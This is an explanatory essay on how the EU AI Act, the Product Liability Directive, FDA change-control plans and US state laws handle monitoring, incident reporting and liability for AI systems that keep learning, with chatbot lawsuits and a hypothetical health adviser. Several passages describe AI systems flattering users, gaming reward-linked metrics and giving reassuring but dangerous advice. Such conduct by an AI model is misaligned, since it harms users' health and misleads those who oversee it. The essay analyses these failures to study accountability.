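The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Most of the duties it imposes after release concern "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. The second is systems for listed uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and border control.

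General chatbots and coding assistants aren't high-risk in themselves, so the monitoring duties below don't cover ChatGPT or Composer in ordinary use. A customer can change this by giving a model a new purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a company that builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of someone else's chatbot. That company becomes the provider (the EU's term for the developer) of a high-risk system. It is less clear what happens if personnel staff only ask a general assistant to summarise CVs.

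The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards weren't ready. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining parts of the Act, but not the main high-risk rules |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
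| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices |

The duty to report incidents is outside the postponed chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists it as starting on 2 August 2026. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that defines these is in the postponed chapter, so the most natural reading is that nobody has to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

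Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear how this exemption applies to agents that keep learning, such as a hiring agent that a company releases in November 2027 and retrains every day. New weights alone perhaps shouldn't count as a significant design change, but a new reward probably should, because it changes what the agent learns to do.

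### Watching and reporting

Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must actively collect and analyse data on how their systems perform for as long as they are in use. The data must let the provider judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the analysis must also cover how the system interacts with other AI systems.

Each provider needs a written monitoring plan. The Commission was going to require a standard template, but the 2026 amendments replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. That leaves providers of hiring and credit systems three months to use it. The article doesn't list any metrics, so a provider could fill its plan with measures that its agent has been trained to improve. A regulator should ask which measures are not part of the agent's reward.

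The deployer has duties too. Article 26 requires it to:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system;
- assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it;
- suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

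If an agent were updated every five hours, six months of logs would span about 880 versions. Banks meet the monitoring duty if they comply with financial regulators' rules on internal governance. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers.

A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, the provider must report the incident as soon as it finds a link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can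 send an incomplete report first.

These deadlines work best for sudden events. Suppose a hiring agent invites 12% of men to interview but only 9% of equally qualified women. No single rejection looks like an incident. After 200 applicants of each sex, the gap is about one standard error and could easily be chance, but after 2,000 of each it is about three standard errors. The provider becomes aware of the problem only if someone compares the two rates, so the reporting duty depends heavily on the monitoring duty.

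After reporting, the provider must investigate and correct the fault. It must not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could hide the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. An agent retrained every five hours would go through 72 versions in 15 days. Routine retraining might not count as part of an investigation, but it would overwrite the evidence unless the provider saved the version involved.

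The 2026 amendments also gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office can inspect a company's premises, demand access to its systems and order it to preserve data. Preservation orders will be especially useful when a system changes several times a day.

### Learning within a plan

Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The predictive policing software described earlier is a clear example of this risk.

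It is less clear whether the rule covers an agent that changes what its users want. If an agent that gives credit advice gradually makes customers comfortable with large debts, their later ratings will reflect its influence, but a lawyer could argue that none of its outputs was "biased". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets the article's robustness rules as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance. An agent that earns higher and higher ratings by flattering people may show no such disruption.

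Before release, a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". Changes to a system that keeps learning are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. Without this exemption, a provider might need a new assessment each time it retrained the system.

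The exception is useful only if the plan sets limits. A plan to "improve the system through customer feedback" would allow almost anything. A better plan for a hiring agent might allow weekly retraining on new applications with the same reward, if accuracy on a fixed test stays above 90% and the gap between men's and women's results stays within two percentage points. A version outside those limits wouldn't be released, and changing the reward would require a new assessment.

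In seven of the eight listed areas, the provider carries out this assessment itself, so it both writes the limits and decides whether they are strict enough. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the original assessment, since a broader one covers more later changes.

A plan can also miss harm that arises from how systems interact. In a hospital example from CERRE, one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider retrains it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The hospital is best placed to notice because it can see both systems.

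### General-purpose models

Models that can do many different tasks come under separate rules. Developers of the most capable ones, which the Act classes as posing systemic risks, must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. These duties apply to the companies behind the main chatbots, but they concern large-scale dangers rather than everyday bad advice.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the code's commitment on allocating responsibility within a company. Developers that sign must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements are more specific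 than OpenAI's governance framework, which names a legal entity.

### Paying for harm in the EU

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but it doesn't compensate people who are harmed. The new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) entitles people to compensation for some kinds of harm, and it explicitly treats software as a product. Member states have to write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products released after that date.

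An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They don't have to show that the company was careless. Several of the rules matter for systems that learn:

- **Learning counts when judging a defect.** A court must consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects it. The directive's preamble states that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes.
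- **Later defects can count too.** A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist at release. This defence fails if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, and this was within the manufacturer's control.
- **Learning can create a new product.** If continued learning substantially modifies a system, the preamble treats it as newly released at that point.

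The first rule is close to a direct answer to Matthias. A company can't avoid paying by proving that its system was unpredictable, because it chose to sell an unpredictable system.

In some countries, manufacturers can also defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. For a product that remains under the manufacturer's control, that knowledge includes what became known after release. A company whose chatbot began to flatter people in 2027 would struggle to argue that nobody knew how to test for flattery.

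The directive also helps people who have no access to a company's logs. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't. A company that deletes old checkpoints to save storage could therefore be more likely to lose such a claim and owe damages.

But the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. The $20 losses in the earlier example wouldn't be covered.

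Courts have yet to settle whether a chatbot that gives dangerous advice is a defective product. The better view is that a chatbot which has learned to give such advice is faulty software, because the fault affects every customer who asks a similar question. Its maker could argue that the advice is just information, so the fault lies in the words and not in the software. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed it had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble likewise states that information isn't a product.

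People can still bring ordinary negligence claims under national law, but they usually have to prove fault. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers disagree about whether to revive such rules.

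### Medical devices and frontier models in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act. For medical software, the closest match to the EU's exception for planned learning is the predetermined change control plan. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve these plans in December 2022, and the agency's current guidance dates from 2025. A plan has three parts:

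1. a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
2. a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update;
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will control the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that detects an irregular heartbeat. Its plan might allow retraining on data from new watch models, as long as the software still catches at least 95% of cases on a fixed test. The company can release an update that passes without further approval, but it can't release one that fails. A change outside the plan, such as detecting a second disease, generally needs a new application.

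The manufacturer can't approve its own plan, unlike most providers under the AI Act's listed uses. The protocol should compare each update with the version the FDA originally authorised, to guard against bio-creep. A plan can only cover changes that somebody thought of, so manufacturers still have to watch for new forms of reward hacking. They must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused, normally within 30 days.

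California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most computationally demanding models to publish and follow a safety framework. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

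Both laws target catastrophes. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Neither law would have required OpenAI to report the flattery in GPT-4o, and neither gives an injured user a right to compensation. Their main duties don't apply to a company with $20 million in revenue that adapts someone else's model.

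California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, addresses a more everyday kind of harm. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for conversations about suicide, and it allows a user injured by a violation to sue.

### What the chatbot lawsuits allege

Most other claims in the United States rely on ordinary state law, chiefly negligence and product liability. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide to proceed, and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The ruling came at an early stage and doesn't bind other courts, though they may find it persuasive. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

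Matthew and Maria Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

Their complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own monitoring. They allege that its systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April 2025. The parents say that nothing in the system ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

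OpenAI denied liability in November 2025, arguing that Adam had broken its rules by getting around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Both sides' claims remain allegations unless a court rules on them.

If the figures are right, the case involves no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. The danger was visible in the data, but nobody had set the flags to trigger any action. OpenAI couldn't have had staff read every flagged message, since it estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. But software could have ranked accounts by the number and severity of their flags, and an account with 20 flags a week would presumably have been near the top.

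Monitoring less would be cruel and a poor legal defence, though such cases might tempt companies to do it because a flag can later prove that they knew about a danger. Negligence also depends on what a reasonable company would have known, and no chatbot company can now plausibly claim that it had no reason to look for suicidal users.

OpenAI makes a different argument about foresight in a case over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, where the unpredictable party is the user rather than the machine. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A victim's widow has replied that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect OpenAI from the suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free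 Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

The number of cases is growing. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) also reports five new private complaints. Public officials can demand changes that benefit all users, whereas a private settlement may compensate one family without changing the product.

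### A health adviser trained on ratings

Suppose a firm licenses another company's language model and sells it as a health adviser under its own brand. Customers rate each answer from one to five stars, and every week the firm fine-tunes the model on the ratings. Because people prefer reassurance, the model learns to give it. After three months, the adviser tells a man with chest pain that he is probably just anxious. He waits two days and has a heart attack that earlier treatment would have prevented.

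Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a real case with some similarities, in which a man alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

In the EU, who must monitor the adviser depends on what the firm intends it to do. If the firm sells it for general wellbeing, it isn't high-risk, and nobody has a duty to monitor it under Article 72 of the AI Act. If the firm intends it to help diagnose illness, it is probably a medical device. The firm must then monitor it under existing medical device law, and from August 2028 under the AI Act too. A clinic that gives the adviser to its patients will be a deployer, with its own duty to monitor.

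The firm chose the medical purpose, the star ratings and the weekly updates, so it is the provider of the adviser and can't pass this duty back to the company that made the original model. Once the high-risk rules apply, the two companies will need a written agreement on what information and technical access the firm receives. Fine-tuning doesn't usually make the firm responsible for the underlying model too. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, that happens only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training.

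If the adviser is a medical device in the EU, the firm has to report the heart attack to the national authority, probably within 10 days because it was an unexpected and serious decline in health. That duty comes from medical device law, and the AI Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights. In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device would normally have 30 days. If the adviser isn't a medical device, probably nobody has to report anything in either place.

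In the EU, the customer can claim compensation from the firm, which put its name on the product and controlled the updates. The firm can't defend itself by arguing that the model was safe when first released. It could argue that advice isn't a product, and this would probably be the hardest part of the case. In the United States, the customer could sue for negligence or a defective design, and a jury might ask why the firm trained a health adviser on customer satisfaction without checking its medical advice.

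| | Had to notice | Had to report | Would probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general wellbeing | Nobody under the AI Act's high-risk rules | Probably nobody | The firm, if a court treats the bad advice as a defect |
| EU, medical device | The firm; from August 2028, also a clinic that deploys it | The firm, probably within 10 days | The firm, on the same condition |
| US, general wellbeing | The firm, as part of reasonable care | Probably nobody | The firm, if it was negligent or the design was defective |
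| US, medical device | The firm | The firm, normally within 30 days | The firm, on similar grounds |

The original developer might have to share the cost if its model was already defective. To find out, an expert could give both versions 200 messages describing warning signs. If the original recommends urgent care in 190 cases and the fine-tuned version in 150, and the fine-tuned version's 50 failures include the original's 10, then fine-tuning caused the other 40, or 80% of its failures. The expert could then run the customer's own message through both versions many times, but only if the firm saved the version he used. If it didn't, an EU court could hold the missing evidence against it.
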